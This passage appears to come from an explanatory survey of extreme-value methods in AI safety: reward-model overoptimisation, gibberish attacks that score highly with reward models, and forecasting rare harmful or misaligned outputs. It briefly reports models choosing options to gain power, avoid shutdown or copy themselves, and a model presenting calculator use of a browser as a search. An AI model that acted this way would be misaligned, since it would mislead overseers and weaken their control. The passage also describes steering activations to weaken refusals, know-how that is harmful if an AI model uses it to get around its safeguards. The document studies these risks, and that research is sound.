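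A limit on the proxy reward does not ensure that V improves. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536 with independent V and X. V had twice the standard deviation of X wherever X's was finite. With normal error, V kept rising. With Student-t or lognormal error, V rose and then started to decline. The decline began at an n of about 100 or 1,000 in five of six cases, and near the top of the range in the other. With Lévy error, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, V never rose clearly above zero.

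### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues made their tail plots for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on random tokens were the inconclusive sample mentioned earlier. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, which is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. The researchers concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails.

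Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama's probability of producing it was around e^(−1,340). A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead answer only with the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out better exploits.

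A light-tailed reward is also only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. If V and X are independent, a heavy upper tail in X would give U one too, but if they are dependent, they can cancel. For example, a reward model might give ordinary scores to a few extremely harmful answers, and the error X = U − V would then be very large for those answers. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for V and X both to be heavy-tailed when U is not. Their samples of ordinary text can't be used to check this, because nobody measured V.

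Later attacks reached much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a leading reward-model benchmark. A fixed substitution of tokens turned each answer into nonsense before scoring. Two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random tokens. The training used no KL penalty. The result proves that very large errors exist, but a heavy tail also requires the base policy to produce such errors often enough, which the result does not show.

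Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated a version of this attack with penalties, using 5,000 prompts. Training with a KL penalty gave the scores a heavier upper tail than training with a Rényi penalty of order 2 or 4. Scores from a second reward model rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under the Rényi penalties. These second scores are a poor measure of quality because the model was rating garbled text without the question.

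In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail of the scores for each prompt and use it to choose between a KL-style and a chi-squared-style selection rule. They first scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. All such distributions are light-tailed in the usual sense, with a reversed Weibull limit. Their adaptive rule did well on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On these questions, ordinary best-of-n often raised accuracy and then lowered it as n grew towards 1,024, even though the scores had an upper limit.

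### Overoptimisation without heavy tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had reported this pattern earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As optimisation moved the policy away from the base model, the gold score rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation. A KL penalty produced a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no measurable gain in the gold score.

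Heavy tails could explain this, but Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility is more likely, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. A small example shows how dependence can have this effect. Suppose half of all answers are good, with V = 1 and normal error of standard deviation 1, and half are bad, with V = −1 and normal error of standard deviation 2. Good answers are about three times as common as bad ones among those scoring above 1, but bad answers are about 800 times as common among those scoring above 6, because their errors vary more. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also produces more bad answers than good ones once β falls below 0.75.

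Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for best-of-n, showing that if normally distributed error varies most among poor answers, a large n can do worse than picking at random. They also checked 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less often correct than average, and all six involved writing code. One of the reward models was a Starling 7B, from the family that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed. Picking the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random.

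The spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where limiting n would help. Best-of-n depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, so raising every score to the eighth power would make the tail much heavier without changing which answer is chosen. Gui and colleagues got much better predictions by checking how often the top-ranked answers were correct. Ordinary ranking accuracy over all answers worked about as well.

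## Forecasting rare model behaviours from small samples

A model can produce extreme behaviour without any selection, because people send it so many queries. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Over a billion queries, a rate just below that would mean almost three million failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, mostly from the AI company Anthropic) proposed a way to learn more from the same test. Language models normally sample each answer at random from a probability distribution, so the same query may get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The elicitation probability p of a query is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Two queries that both got refusals in a test might have elicitation probabilities of one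 in a hundred and one in a trillion. The largest elicitation probabilities in the test indicate how close the model is to misbehaving.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n future queries.

- **Worst-query risk** is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
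- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when the riskiest query is unlikely to produce a bad answer. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

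The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises from −∞ to ∞ as p goes from 0 to 1. It is −3.3 when p is one in a trillion and 0.37 when p is one half.

Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum score has a Gumbel limit (ξ = 0). High scores then have a roughly exponential tail, so the logarithm of their tail function is close to a straight line:

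log F̄(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The score ψₙ that one query in n exceeds has a tail function of 1/n. Therefore −log n = aψₙ + b, and

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

(The published formula has the wrong sign on b.) If pₙ is the elicitation probability with this score, then −log pₙ = e^(−ψₙ), which gives

−log pₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

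Because a is negative, −log pₙ falls as a power of n, shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 10⁻¹², and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁹. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied −log₁₀ p by 0.75, from 12 to 9. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, gives 9 × 0.75² = 5.06, or a forecast probability of about 9 in a million. If −log₁₀ p had been 9.5 instead of 9 at 1,000 queries, the forecast would have been about 1 in a million.

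The actual method uses ten points instead of two, but even if the tail is exactly exponential, the slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value. If we hold the value at 1,000 fixed, an error of that size could put the forecast in the example anywhere from about 1 to 60 in a million.

The forecast is still worth attempting because most of the risk may come from queries too rare for the test to sample well. If the line in the example holds throughout, queries rarer than one in a thousand account for more than 99% of the average elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 queries would contain about one of them.

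### How accurate the forecasts were

In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful answer. This calculation takes little compute, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but it leaves out all other wordings of the answer. To forecast how often the behaviour occurs, they used the probability of a single key word given the words before it, which more often exceeds a threshold.

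For worst-query risk, they repeatedly split the queries into a test set of 100 to 1,000 and a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

In a separate experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application. Under each one, the model answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here the elicitation probability is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option.

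The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, using their mean and standard deviation. Jones and colleagues call this baseline log-normal because −log p is log-normal when the score is normal. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Error, tail fit | Error, log-normal baseline |
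| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The misuse forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

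The baseline does worst on behaviour frequency because a small error in the score becomes a large error in how many queries exceed it. With the slope in the example above, an error of 0.29 in the score changes the forecast frequency tenfold. The random choice of test queries also adds error. When Jones and colleagues averaged the frequency forecasts from many random test sets, the error for misuse fell from 0.80 to 0.38, but a developer with only one test set cannot do this.

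The errors in forecasting worst-query risk for misaligned choices are small partly because many of the probabilities were already large. In cases where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 0.5, the tail fit's error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on groups of ten questions.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word, regardless of how the rest was worded. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no future query would be worse than the worst one in the test. When the largest elicitation probability exceeded 0.5 in deployment but not in the test, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

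In safety decisions, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The tail fit underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of misuse forecasts and 24% of forecasts for misaligned choices, while the baseline did so in 72% and over 90%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they expect of an unbiased method. However, they forecast the value that one query in n exceeds, and the maximum of n draws would exceed even a perfect estimate of that value 63% of the time. The tail fit therefore leans towards overestimates more than the comparison with 50% suggests.

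They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for queries that make another misbehave. They could generate many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or 10 to 100 times fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

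### Whether the line stays straight

The argument for a Gumbel limit rests on an analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of that computing power. Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, and might follow a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't establish that the tail has the required shape.

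The comparison with the baseline is good evidence that the middle of the distribution is a poor guide to its tail, but weaker evidence that the tail is straight. Normal scores also have a Gumbel limit, so both methods are compatible with the same theorem. The methods differ in the data they use, since one fits the ten highest scores and the other fits the whole distribution.

The difference matters more the further the forecast extends. The table continues the example in two ways, both matching the readings at 100 and 1,000 queries. One assumes an exactly straight line, and the other assumes normally distributed scores, for which the line gradually bends downwards.

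| Number of queries | Worst query, straight line | Worst query, normal scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 9 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 160 in a million | 15 in a million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Curvature of this kind may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts in the red-teaming experiment tended to be slightly too high, and more so at longer range, which they report but do not explain. For misaligned choices, with test sets of 100 queries, the share of underestimates fell from 27% at 10,000 deployment queries to 17% at 90,000. But the average error for misuse did not grow steadily. With 1,000 test queries, it was 1.29 at 10,000 deployment queries and 1.21 at 90,000, so noise probably matters more than curvature over this range.

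An exactly straight line also implies that p approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. The forecast will therefore eventually be too high for a behaviour that the model is incapable of, or one that a safeguard keeps below some maximum probability. It could also be much too low. If one query in a million uses a trick that works nearly every time, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores will not reflect it.

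Estimating ξ from the data would allow for some of these shapes, but ten points are too few, since even the 152 in Coles's rainfall example left ξ very uncertain. Jones and colleagues leave testing which limit fits and adding uncertainty estimates to future work. Their simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested.

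The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would answer one of the original requests harmfully about once in a million samples, but would answer one of its rewordings harmfully in 19% of samples. These were ordinary paraphrases, and a determined attacker would keep rewording the request until the model complied.

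### Directed sampling

A tail fit needs accurate elicitation probabilities for the most dangerous queries. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 30% takes roughly 100,000 ordinary samples. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a different distribution, one that produces the behaviour more often, and correcting for the change. If P is the original model and Q the altered one, the estimate is the average over Q's answers of

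(P(answer)/Q(answer)) × (1 if the answer is harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so half the time. The harmful answers then have an average weight of 1/5,000, and half of all samples contribute to the estimate. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model produces some kind of harmful answer much more often than the altered one does, because that kind will rarely appear in the samples.

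Angell and colleagues create the altered model by changing the original model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They limit the danger by mixing in the original model's token probabilities or switching back to the original model partway through an answer. For a fixed query, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests at least once.

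They then forecast the worst elicitation probability among unseen queries, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the predicted set was only about 2.3 times the size of the sample. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and another model to judge which answers are harmful.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead made the model deterministic and varied the input. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions and estimated how often very small models would output a particular token. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, they ran about four billion inputs for each distribution and model. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 inputs.

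Two of Wu and Hilton's methods are forms of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. Their main alternative splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 samples into about four billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolating from activations because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

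Multilevel splitting, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short random prompt. They drew 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. Small random changes to those prompts, accepted only if the response stayed above 878 tokens, produced a new set of 1,000. Two more rounds raised the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

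0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 in 10,000

This required 3,700 calls to the model and no access to its weights. For GPT-5.4, the same method gave 1.3% after 1,900 calls. But the prompts were artificial strings built from the vocabulary of a small open model, and in tests on other models, switching to a different small model changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Splitting also needs a quantity that rises gradually towards the event, as response length does, whereas a refusal gives much less indication of how close the model came to complying.

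In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to internal activations in Wu and Hilton's setting. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the older method, which assumes independence, on two of the three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. By the same reasoning, the upward bias of Jones and colleagues' forecasts may be acceptable in a safety audit but a problem for someone allocating a budget.

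*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studied completions of a single fixed prompt by a very small model trained on children's stories. The researchers repeatedly cut a completion at some point, regenerated the rest and favoured changes that made the text harder to read, then corrected for this preference. With about 400 million generated tokens, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could with the same number. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest texts by nearly 100%, so these are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

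### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) addressed the problem of unrepresentative queries in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. Their forecast is the rate of bad behaviour among the replacements, without extrapolation to rarer events.

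OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

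Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for any method that assumes future queries will resemble past ones, at least for ordinary users over a few months, but it provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to a new model.

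OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The company therefore still relies on adversarial testing for the rarest risks. A tail fit could in principle extend the forecasts to rarer behaviours if the developer measured elicitation probabilities on the replayed conversations. This would require many answers per conversation, but the developer has the model weights and could use importance sampling to reduce the number.
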